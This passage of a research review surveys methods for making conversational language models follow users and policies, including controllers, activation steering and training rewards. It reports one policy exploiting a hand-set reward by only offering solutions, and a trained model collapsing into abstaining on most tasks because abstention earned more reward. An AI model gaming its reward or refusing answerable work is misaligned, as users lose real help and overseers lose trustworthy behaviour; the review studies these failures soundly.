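The patients are open to change, resistant to it, or receptive, which means unmotivated at first but willing to reconsider. Each round of training draws one type of patient and copies the master policy. The program trains the sub-policies with the copy fixed, then the copy with the sub-policies fixed. A method called MAML uses the result to adjust the original master policy so that a little further training will suit it to any of the three types. Training took 41 rounds of 455 conversations, with a small Mistral model as the patient.

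| Simulated conversations | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 235 | 106 |
| DREAM without MAML | 233 | 106 |
| DREAM without the two levels | 290 | 169 |
| Full DREAM | 394 | 132 |

The first two phases are worth 300 points, so the average DREAM conversation had probably reached the third phase, while the average conversation with the plain model had not completed the second. But the difference is significant only at *p* < 0.1, and the researchers trained each version once and evaluated it on few conversations.

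The version without two levels ended up using only one act, giving solutions, which motivational interviewing discourages because patients should find the solutions themselves. It still scored higher than the plain model. Galland and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit their hand-set reward, and this one seems to have done so. Planners trained on simulated users for bargaining and persuasion have a similar weakness.

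The researchers then tested the full system with 56 people, who spoke in French with an animated counsellor. DREAM chose the acts for 27 people, and a plain model handled the whole task for the other 29. Both versions used Mistral Large, and the plain model's prompt also explained motivational interviewing. Before the conversation, the researchers used a questionnaire to assign each person to one of the three types, and those in the DREAM group received a version trained further for their type.

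People reported more rapport with DREAM than with the plain model, at 3.42 out of 5 compared with 2.95 (*p* = 0.04). This result is less certain than it looks, because the averages for the individual questions give the plain model 3.04, which would make *p* about 0.09 with the reported spread.

The other measures showed no significant difference. People rated the two counsellors about equally on the principles of motivational interviewing (*p* = 0.51), and their motivation to change after the conversation did not depend on which counsellor they had (*p* = 0.36). Galland and colleagues interpret a possible interaction between counsellor and patient type (*p* = 0.14) as a sign that DREAM adapts to people, but chance could easily produce it. About 71% of participants were of one type, open to change, and 84% chose to discuss exercise, so the study hardly tested the adaptation.

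Answers to individual questions suggest that the instructions made DREAM seem warmer (3.89 compared with 2.85 out of 5), but also made it push people more often when they were unwilling to continue (2.63 compared with 2.03 out of 4) and focus more often on their weaknesses (2.19 compared with 1.62). The researchers report no significance tests for these questions. The prompt already produced acceptable interviews, and the clearest benefit the controller may have added was rapport.

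### Steering from inside

An instructed model can still write something else. Avsian and colleagues reduce this risk with Latent-IM, their speech system of July 2026. After a small network has predicted the next move from the model's activations, the system pushes the activations towards that move at every token:

*h*′ = *h* + α *c* *v*

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* is a direction associated with the move, *c* is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. To find *v* for queries, for example, the researchers recorded how the activations changed at the first token of each human reply in the training data, then calculated the direction that best separated queries from other moves. Directions learned from the map conversations worked without adjustment on two other tasks.

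In a test on one model, steering raised the share of replies that were queries from 5% to 96%, and the share that were explanations from 7% to 70%. Across all the moves, the model made the intended one 33% of the time without steering and 64% of the time at a steering strength of α = 1. Doubling the steering strength to α = 2 lowered this to 55%.

Two pushes can also interfere with each other. Another direction controls when a reply ends, and varying it changed the average length from 71.3 words to 10.4. Using it to shorten explanations reduced the share of those replies that actually explained something from 76% to 28%, so Latent-IM shortens only acknowledgements, queries and answers.

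Steering requires access to the model's activations, and it can make an act more or less likely but can't guarantee it. It could make a bank's agent more likely to ask for consent, but it could not prevent the agent from changing a password without consent. When the same models were fine-tuned on human replies, they matched the human's move about as often as with Latent-IM (46.6% compared with 46.9%), and their wording was closer to the human's.

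### Correcting what the model has written

A controller can also let the model produce a concrete output and then repair it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) does this with database queries. In its main tests, a model helps a tourist find a hotel, restaurant or attraction in Cambridge. Before it replies, the model writes a query such as "hotel, north, four stars".

The design follows from what classifiers could detect in the activations of eight models. A simple classifier reading the activations just before a model wrote its query could usually detect which details the user had specified, such as the area or the price range (F1 of 0.75 to 0.81), but it identified the exact value only 18% to 31% of the time. A classifier reading the activations where the user had stated the value identified it 96% to 99% of the time.

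After a user changed a detail, the model could still read the old value and was still influenced by it. The researchers collected queries in which a model had used an outdated value, then blocked its attention to the old mention. This corrected 17 of 28 errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These corrections are direct evidence that replaced values can cause errors by remaining in the history, as the tests with accepted and rejected proposals suggested.

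The State-Action Controller therefore takes the presence of a detail from the activations and its value from the user's words. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the user has specified a certain detail. The controller works in four steps:

1. If the detail is missing from the query and *p* is above 0.70, propose adding it. If it is present and *p* is below 0.50, propose deleting it. Otherwise, leave the model's decision alone.
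2. Cancel a deletion if the user's own messages support the detail.
3. Fill in an added detail with the value the user stated most recently. Replace an existing value only if the user later gave a different one in words that signal a change.
4. Check the edited query, and run the model's original if the new one is invalid.

Dokme and Heck tested three pairs of thresholds, each giving the controller a different amount of authority, and a separately trained tracker that writes a complete new query each time. The table gives averages for five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each tested with 1,000 simulated users.

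| | Exact queries | Wrong queries repaired | Correct queries kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | – | 100% | 27.2% |
| Controller, only when confident (0.90 and 0.30) | 53.4% | 26.8% | 99.5% | 34.9% |
| Controller, main setting (0.70 and 0.50) | 62.1% | 40.1% | 96.5% | 37.1% |
| Controller, decides every detail (0.50 and 0.50) | 61.7% | 41.7% | 91.8% | 36.0% |
| Tracker rewrites the query | 54.9% | 40.2% | 65.4% | 37.2% |

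Deciding every detail repaired slightly more wrong queries than the main setting but broke more than twice as many correct ones. The tracker repaired about as many wrong queries as the main setting but broke a third of the correct ones, because it discarded the model's queries even when they were correct. Better queries solve only part of the problem, since the models still completed only 42.3% of the tasks when the researchers supplied nearly perfect ones.

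The simulated users spoke in templates, so Dokme and Heck also replayed 4,490 turns from 911 conversations written by people. The controller raised the share of exact queries from 16.8% to 32.6%. It reduced unsupported details from 1.16 to 0.53 per query and missing details from 1.25 to 0.97. It also broke a correct query on 0.97% of turns, which is about 44 turns per model, or 6% of the queries that had been correct. It repaired about 17 queries for each one it broke.

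Exact queries rose by 27.5 percentage points when the user had stated every value, but by only 3.8 points when the user had stated some values and the assistant had supplied the others. The controller does not read the assistant's messages, so it misses the hotel's name when the assistant recommends a hotel and the user answers "book it". The replay could not measure completed tasks because the conversations were fixed, and it left out turns that involved more than one kind of place.

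Correction adds little time at run time. On one graphics card, the edit took 5 to 7 milliseconds, while the model took 655 to 1,202 milliseconds to write its query. Like steering, though, correction requires access to the model's activations.

### Replying in the model's place

In work of October 2026, Vatsa and Eiers go furthest. Their Bellman language model is an ordinary model inside a program that replies itself whenever the recorded facts settle what to send. The name comes from Richard Bellman's equation for the best move in each state:

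*V*(*s*) = minₐ [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ]

*V*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state *s*, *c* is the cost of move *a*, and the sum covers the states that may follow. The designer estimates the costs and probabilities from past conversations and solves the problem once, before any new conversation begins.

The main example is technical support for a phone company. Suppose a customer cannot send picture messages, and eight past cases show three possible faults. Roaming was off in six cases, airplane mode was on in four, and the phone was restricted to an old network in four. Checking for either of the first two faults takes one customer turn, and checking for the third takes two. The probability of each fault divided by the turns needed to check for it is therefore 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the program asks about them in that order. This order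 takes 21 customer turns over the eight cases, while the other five orders take 22 to 30.

Simple rules convert each message into a state that records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix and the next check to make. If the state determines the next message or operation, the program sends it from a template. Otherwise, the model writes the reply, for example when the customer asks where to find a setting. The program can also block the model. If the model tries to pass the customer to a human while checks remain, the program lists those checks and asks the model again, up to three times.

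The researchers tested the design on customer-service tasks from a benchmark, with a language model playing the customer. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on one set of 114 tasks.

| | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Policy in the prompt, as a checklist | 69 | 23.1 |
| Policy in the prompt, with the exact wording of each message | 99 | 19.4 |
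| Program sends settled moves, model handles the rest | 102 | 4.9 |
| Program alone, with no language model | 90 | 0 |

Qwen used the policy well as advice, especially when the prompt included the exact wording. But it still had to generate every reply, so the advice saved no calls. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 111 of these tasks alone and 113 with the program, which cut the calls from 17.0 to 0.61. On a later set of tasks, an improved program cut the cost of an Opus conversation from $0.49 to $0.012.

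The mathematics contributed less to success than one might expect from the name. The program and Qwen together solved 97 tasks with the checks in random order and 103 with the checks in the order given in the company's guide. Most of the gain came from making every check and not giving up early. In 76 of the 83 tasks that Qwen failed when working alone, it had passed the customer to a human while there was still something to try.

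Templates also prevent most unfaithful wording, because the model cannot add invented details to a fixed message. However, the controllers require work in advance. Each field needed 300 to 1,250 lines of code, which a coding agent wrote under the researchers' direction, and the researchers built the telephone controller three times to correct its failures. Customers also had to send slightly more messages, 31.5 per conversation with Opus inside the program compared with 28.2 with Opus alone.

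The approach suits only work in which the same decisions recur. The program's state determined 98% of Opus's turns in telephone support but only 15% to 22% of a coding agent's turns, because that agent mostly wrote new code. The researchers' controllers did not improve results on two retail benchmarks, where the model alone already solved most tasks.

### When the controller misreads the user

All of these controllers depend on an interpretation of the conversation, and a controller's authority affects how much harm a wrong interpretation does. DREAM identifies the patient's acts with a prompted language model that has an F1 of 0.7, averaged over the types of act. If it misread three in ten messages, a conversation with 20 patient messages would contain six errors, although F1 does not directly measure the share of messages misread.

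Suppose the patient writes, "I never thought of it as a problem", meaning that it isn't one, and the recogniser wrongly records a new insight. That is half of what the reward requires to complete the third phase. The count never goes down, so the master policy may move to planning too soon and keep acting on the mistake. The language model receives the patient's message and may phrase the next question tactfully, but its instruction is still to plan. If the controller had only advised it, the model could have asked what the patient meant.

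The policy may learn to tolerate some of these errors, because it is trained with the same recogniser. But the recogniser also determines the reward, so the policy can receive undeserved reward when the recogniser misreads a message.

In Latent-IM, a wrong prediction pushes every token of the reply in the wrong direction. The network predicted the human's move correctly 60% of the time, so this happens often, though some of the "wrong" moves would also have been reasonable. A moderate push leaves the model some room to answer differently. After the reply, the system reads the conversation again and, unlike DREAM, keeps no count that would carry the error forward.

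With the State-Action Controller, a misreading usually affects one detail of one query, and the user's words can override a deletion. But the controller can take values only from the user's messages. In a replay of queries with missing details, it restored 83% of the details for which the model did not favour a wrong value, but only 13% of the 198 for which the model did. For 112 of those 198, the user's messages contained no usable value, and for another 60 the controller found a wrong value.

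A misreading has the most direct effect when the program replies in the model's place. In training conversations, Vatsa and Eiers' rules correctly identified whether the customer's problem was fixed in 95.7% of turns, and most of the errors were failures misread as successes. The program closes the conversation when it classifies the problem as fixed, so such an error can leave a customer with a phone that still does not work. Passing unfamiliar messages to the model does not prevent this, because the program does not recognize a misread message as unfamiliar. However, most misreadings must have been harmless or recoverable, since the last version with Qwen failed only 5 of 114 tasks.

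Enforcement can therefore help in one setting and do harm in another. Zhang and colleagues applied their program to an airline's written policy, and it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. In another benchmark, the program had to judge from free text whether it was time for an action. Showing the agent the record worked at least as well as enforcement in that benchmark, and enforcing the program's judgment made the smaller model perform worse than when it had only the conversation.

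A designer can give the controller different levels of authority within one conversation. A bank's program could block any password change without verified identity and recorded consent, instruct the model to ask for whichever is missing, and let the model answer questions about fees in its own words. The program should also ask the customer to confirm an action when the expected harm of misreading a message exceeds the inconvenience of asking. If a mistaken password change does 100 times as much harm as an extra question, confirmation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1%. None of the readers measured here kept its error rate that low on every kind of message.

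## Can training make the model itself easier to steer?

A controller is an extra program that limits what the model can do in a particular conversation. Training changes the model itself, so no such program is needed once the model is in use. Many researchers start from the claim that ordinary training causes part of the problem. For example, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *Found in Conversation* that models answer too early partly because standard training rewards only the next reply.

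### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train models on maths and code. The model writes several replies to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct replies more likely. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so guessing sometimes earns a reward but asking for a missing detail never does.

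In January 2026, *ICPO* reported that after this training, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters attempted an answer more often, and asked for clarification or expressed doubt less often, when a maths problem began with missing details. Their replies also became less varied.

After this training, accuracy on maths problems revealed in pieces rose from 17.0% to 26.1% for the smaller model and from 35.4% to 47.2% for the larger one. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the training impairs multi-turn conversation. Getting better at maths probably helped the models more than overconfidence hurt them.

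There is better evidence that the training makes models less likely to say that they cannot answer. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations, rewarding only correct answers. The model recognized that details were missing in 23.0% of unsolvable conversations before training and 17.4% afterwards.

### Rewarding a request for the missing detail

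*ICPO* changes the reward. DeepSeek-V3 removes one or two conditions from some training problems, making them unsolvable, and classifies the model's replies. The reward is 1 for a correct answer to a complete problem, or for a reply to an incomplete one that asks for details, discusses the problem, hedges or declines to answer. All other replies get 0.

The model writes *G* replies to each problem, and a program compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the others in the group:

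*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Training then maximizes

(1/*G*) Σ min[ ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − α, 1 + α) *A*ᵢ ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

ρᵢ is the probability of reply *i* under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio close to 1, which limits how far one update can move the model. The last term penalizes the model π for moving away from a reference model π₀. Suppose two of eight replies to an incomplete problem ask for the missing detail and six guess. The mean reward is 0.25, so *A* is 1.73 for each question and −0.58 for each guess. Training therefore makes questions more likely.

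With this reward, the two models scored 32.8% and 55.4% on problems revealed in pieces, 6.7 and 8.2 points more than with the ordinary reward. The paper's headline gain of 75% is relative to the untrained models, although the text also describes it as a gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on complete competition problems was about the same with either reward.

The training used single messages, and the improvement transferred to conversations, but the researchers tested this only on maths. The reward is also the same for a flat refusal and a precise question, so it doesn't teach the model which helps the user more.

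### Conversations in which some pieces never arrive

Li and colleagues train on whole conversations in which a problem arrives in pieces, and only the model's last reply can earn a reward. In a share *m* of the conversations, the program withholds some pieces, and the model should end by abstaining. Training maximizes the expected reward

(1 − *m*) · P(correct answer | all pieces revealed) + *m* · P(abstains | pieces withheld)

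Early in training, long conversations seldom end in a correct answer, so the model has few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore use a curriculum that starts with complete problems and moves on to problems split into two pieces. They add another piece, up to a total of five, whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

Three Qwen models were trained on 1,000 maths and 1,000 programming problems, with *m* set to 10%. The tests also covered two kinds of task that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including a version trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro.

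| Qwen3-8B | Before training | Imitation | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths in pieces | 72.8 | 75.6 | 82.2 |
| Code in pieces | 35.0 | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| Database queries in pieces (not in training) | 46.1 | 40.2 | 63.2 |
| Actions in pieces (not in training) | 48.5 | 41.6 | 52.3 |
| Abstained when pieces were missing | 33.5% | 49.0% | 73.4% |

The gain on database queries is good evidence of transfer. However, the trained model still scored only 52.3 on actions when the task came in pieces, compared with 97.4 when all the pieces came in one message.

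### Learning from a copy that sees the whole task

A reward at the end of a conversation does not identify which words caused a failure. Distillation gives more detailed guidance because a second model, the teacher, supplies a target for every token. Here, the teacher does not need to be stronger than the model being trained, since most models already do well when they receive the whole task in one message.

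Intent-OPSD, which Chen and colleagues propose alongside their benchmark Intent-Eval, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the full dialogue, including proposals that the user accepted or rejected. The teacher, which does not change during training, receives a single message containing the current task. If the chef's bill was for 4 bags of onions and the user has accepted a change to 2, the teacher's message lists only 2. If the user has rejected the change, it lists only 4.

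The student writes the final answer. At each token *t*, both copies read the answer so far and assign probabilities to the next token, *p*ₜ for the student and *q*ₜ for the teacher. For an answer of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ JS(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ), with JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*) and *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two copies agree. Training averages this loss over the four kinds of dialogue in Intent-Eval.

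Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 26 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. Ordinary fine-tuning using the same dialogues and the teacher's correct answers reached 47.39%.

| Average accuracy | Before training | Fine-tuning on answers | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in pieces | 46.10% | 55.57% | 59.42% |
| With two neutral questions | 42.71% | 51.83% | 55.55% |
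| With an accepted change | 40.96% | 43.03% | 50.93% |
| With a rejected change | 31.46% | 39.13% | 38.57% |

After a rejected change, Intent-OPSD was no better than fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths fell from 37.86% to 23.30%. Intent-OPSD's gains were about 21 points on actions, 12 on database queries, 8 on maths and 2 on code. Before training, the four models averaged 84.9% when the original task came in one message, so Intent-OPSD recovered only about a third of what they lost when the task was split across several messages.

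The gains carried over to longer dialogues. With one to four added rounds of questions or rejected proposals, Intent-OPSD stayed 9.6 to 11.7 points above the untrained models. But when users proposed and rejected four changes in a row, fine-tuning did better than Intent-OPSD (38.6% versus 35.2%). Training and testing used the same four kinds of task, so the experiment does not show transfer to new ones.

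### Canonical-context distillation

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, provide the missing test of transfer. Their method, canonical-context distillation, also has a frozen copy of the model read the complete task while the student reads the conversation. They trained only on maths problems and used a different loss:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ)

The training loss has no upper limit, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69. The loss therefore heavily penalizes a token to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a probability near zero. In the snowball problem, that token could be the "3" left over from the early answer of 3 hours. Swapping the student and teacher distributions in the formula gave a smaller gain.

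The table compares training methods for Qwen3-8B. The five other kinds of task are code, actions, database queries, table captions and summaries.

| Average score, trained on maths only | Maths in pieces | Five other kinds in pieces | All six kinds in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9 | 36.9 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 65.9 | 46.1 | 64.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 74.8 | 34.9 | 66.4 |
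| Canonical-context distillation | 82.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved conversational performance on maths but not on the other tasks. This supports a milder version of the original criticism, that rewarding correct answers does not teach a model to handle conversations in general. Canonical-context distillation improved both maths and the other tasks. But fine-tuning also raised the score on the other tasks by 9.2 points without improving maths, so part of the transfer may come from something simpler than better use of the user's details, such as learning to give a complete final answer.

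Canonical-context distillation gained 13.5 points over all six kinds of task. This does not show that it is better than Intent-OPSD, because Lin and colleagues tested users who only add details, while most of Chen and colleagues' dialogues also contain questions or proposed changes. Canonical-context distillation has no rule for what to show the teacher after a user changes their mind. Both methods are also limited by the teacher, because the student learns the teacher's mistakes on the complete task.

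Lin and colleagues also inserted a wrong solution into complete maths problems. When it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. When it appeared as a hint from the user, the untrained model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. Ignoring a wrong hint is useful in maths, but a steerable model must also accept legitimate corrections, which this test does not measure.

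### Training the replies in the middle

Intent-OPSD and canonical-context distillation train only the final answer, although earlier replies can cause the problem. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted all of Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies and had it write the final answer again. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths and from 16.8% to 54.5% on actions. Newer models gained only a little on average when "Acknowledged" replaced their replies, so the harm from earlier replies seems to vary greatly between models.

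Their method therefore trains one of the middle replies in each conversation as well. For that reply, the teacher sees the user's messages so far but none of the model's own replies and no later details. The combined loss is

*L* = *L*(final answer) + *w* · *L*(middle reply)

The weight *w* is smaller when the teacher assigns the student's reply a very low probability, because the teacher's guidance on such replies is less reliable.

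Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8 to 66.1 across maths, code, actions and database queries. The average was 53.0 with fine-tuning, 55.2 with reinforcement learning on correct answers, and 61.6 when the researchers left out the middle replies. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 50.7 to 66.1. The main results use a separate adapter for each kind of task, but one adapter trained on all four did at least as well, averaging 68.3 after a longer run.

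### Training a model to lead the conversation

In persuasion or counselling, following the user's instructions is not enough, because the model has to influence where the conversation goes. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, trained a model for this by rewriting unsuccessful conversations. Their idea is that a better message is easier to find once you know how the other person reacted. The method has four steps:

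1. A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests a better message at some point in it.
2. Another model, trained on human conversations, writes a likely continuation from that point.
3. A language model estimates the reward, such as the size of a donation.
4. The agent learns from the original and rewritten conversations together, without holding any new ones.

The last step estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected reward after adding token *a* to conversation *s*, and *V*(*s*), the best expected reward from *s*. Training minimizes the average of two squared errors:

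[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]² and [maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)]²

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the conversation that follows, and γ is the same discount on later rewards that planners use. The agent then chooses tokens with probability

π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π₀(*a* | *s*) · exp(α[*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)])

where π₀ is a model that imitates the conversations and α sets how strongly the estimated rewards change its choices.

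In the user study, 15 people talked with agents that asked them to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. The trained agent, based on the small model LLaMA-7b, received $0.57 on average. A similar agent trained on invented conversations received $0.52, a prompted GPT-3.5 agent received $0.51, and GDP-Zero, the tree-search planner, received $0.42. The standard deviation for the trained agent was $0.75, so its lead over the next two agents could easily be chance.

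With simulated donors, the trained agent received $0.85 and the next best agent $0.64. The claim that the method greatly outperforms earlier agents is therefore supported mainly by simulation. Half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, and Hong and colleagues suggest that their agent's advantage comes from handling such donors.

Later research also rewards results that depend on several turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec list methods from 2024 and 2025 that reward whole conversations or individual turns, and DREAM's policy for motivational interviews learns from rewards that build up over a conversation. Unlike Hong and colleagues, who train the agent that writes the messages, DREAM trains a controller.

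### Does a model that learns to wait become evasive?

It can, if training rewards abstaining too often. Li and colleagues varied the share of training conversations with missing pieces. The table shows how much of its one-message score Qwen3-1.7B kept when tasks were split across several messages.

| Training conversations with missing pieces | Share of one-message score kept | Abstained when pieces were missing |
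|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The collapse happens because always abstaining can earn more reward than always answering. Always abstaining earns an average reward of *m*, while always answering earns (1 − *m*)*a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy when it has every piece. Abstaining therefore earns more if *m* > *a*/(1 + *a*). Qwen3-1.7B began with an accuracy of about 30% on the maths and code tasks, so its threshold was about 23%. A model that could tell complete tasks from incomplete ones would earn more than either strategy, but always abstaining is easier to learn.

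Chen, Wu and Leskovec reduced this risk with two stages of training. They first fine-tuned models on examples of waiting and asking for specific details, then distilled the final answers from a copy that was given all the pieces in one message. The first stage alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems given in pieces from 44.7% to 55.6%, but they report that it made models wait too often. After the second stage, accuracy was 71.7%, about the same as when the whole problem came in a single message.

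Before training, the five models still had not attempted an answer in 5.0% to 22.2% of conversations after receiving every piece. Training reduced this to between 0.9% and 3.3%. Conversations took the same number of turns as before, and four of the models wrote 17% to 33% fewer tokens because they no longer produced long, premature solutions.

These results address the worry about evasiveness better than the worry about slowness. The simulated user supplies the next piece whatever the model writes, so a needless question does no harm in the simulation. Real users may have no more details to give, or may prefer a provisional answer over being asked another question.

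### Does native ability make outside controllers unnecessary?

Lin and colleagues argue that a model should be able to use a completed conversation correctly without a program that repairs the history. On maths problems given in pieces, their trained Qwen3-8B scored 82.5%. The untrained model scored 72.8% when prompted to reset before answering and 67.0% when prompted to wait until the task was complete.

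Chen, Wu and Leskovec found even less benefit from outside help. When GPT-4o-mini decided at each turn whether the model had enough information to answer, accuracy fell for all five models, with Phi-4 dropping from 61.2% to 42.5%. A rule in the system prompt helped two models and harmed three. Their training method did better than either, with scores from 60.4% to 82.4%.

However, these were simple prompts and judges that had no reliable record of the conversation and could not block an operation. The trained models were also small and open, and a company that uses a closed model may be unable to train it this way. Transfer to new tasks can also require more training. Chen, Wu and Leskovec fine-tuned each model on 45 to 201 further examples per task to extend their results to database queries and actions.

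The tests also score only the answer, so they do not show whether training makes a model take required steps in order. Even Phi-4's 82.4% after training would be far too low for a step such as obtaining consent, which a program can enforce.

Training could help such a program by making the model less likely to misread what the user has decided. Intent-OPSD trains a closely related skill, but its results are weak after a change is rejected, so the skill is still unreliable.
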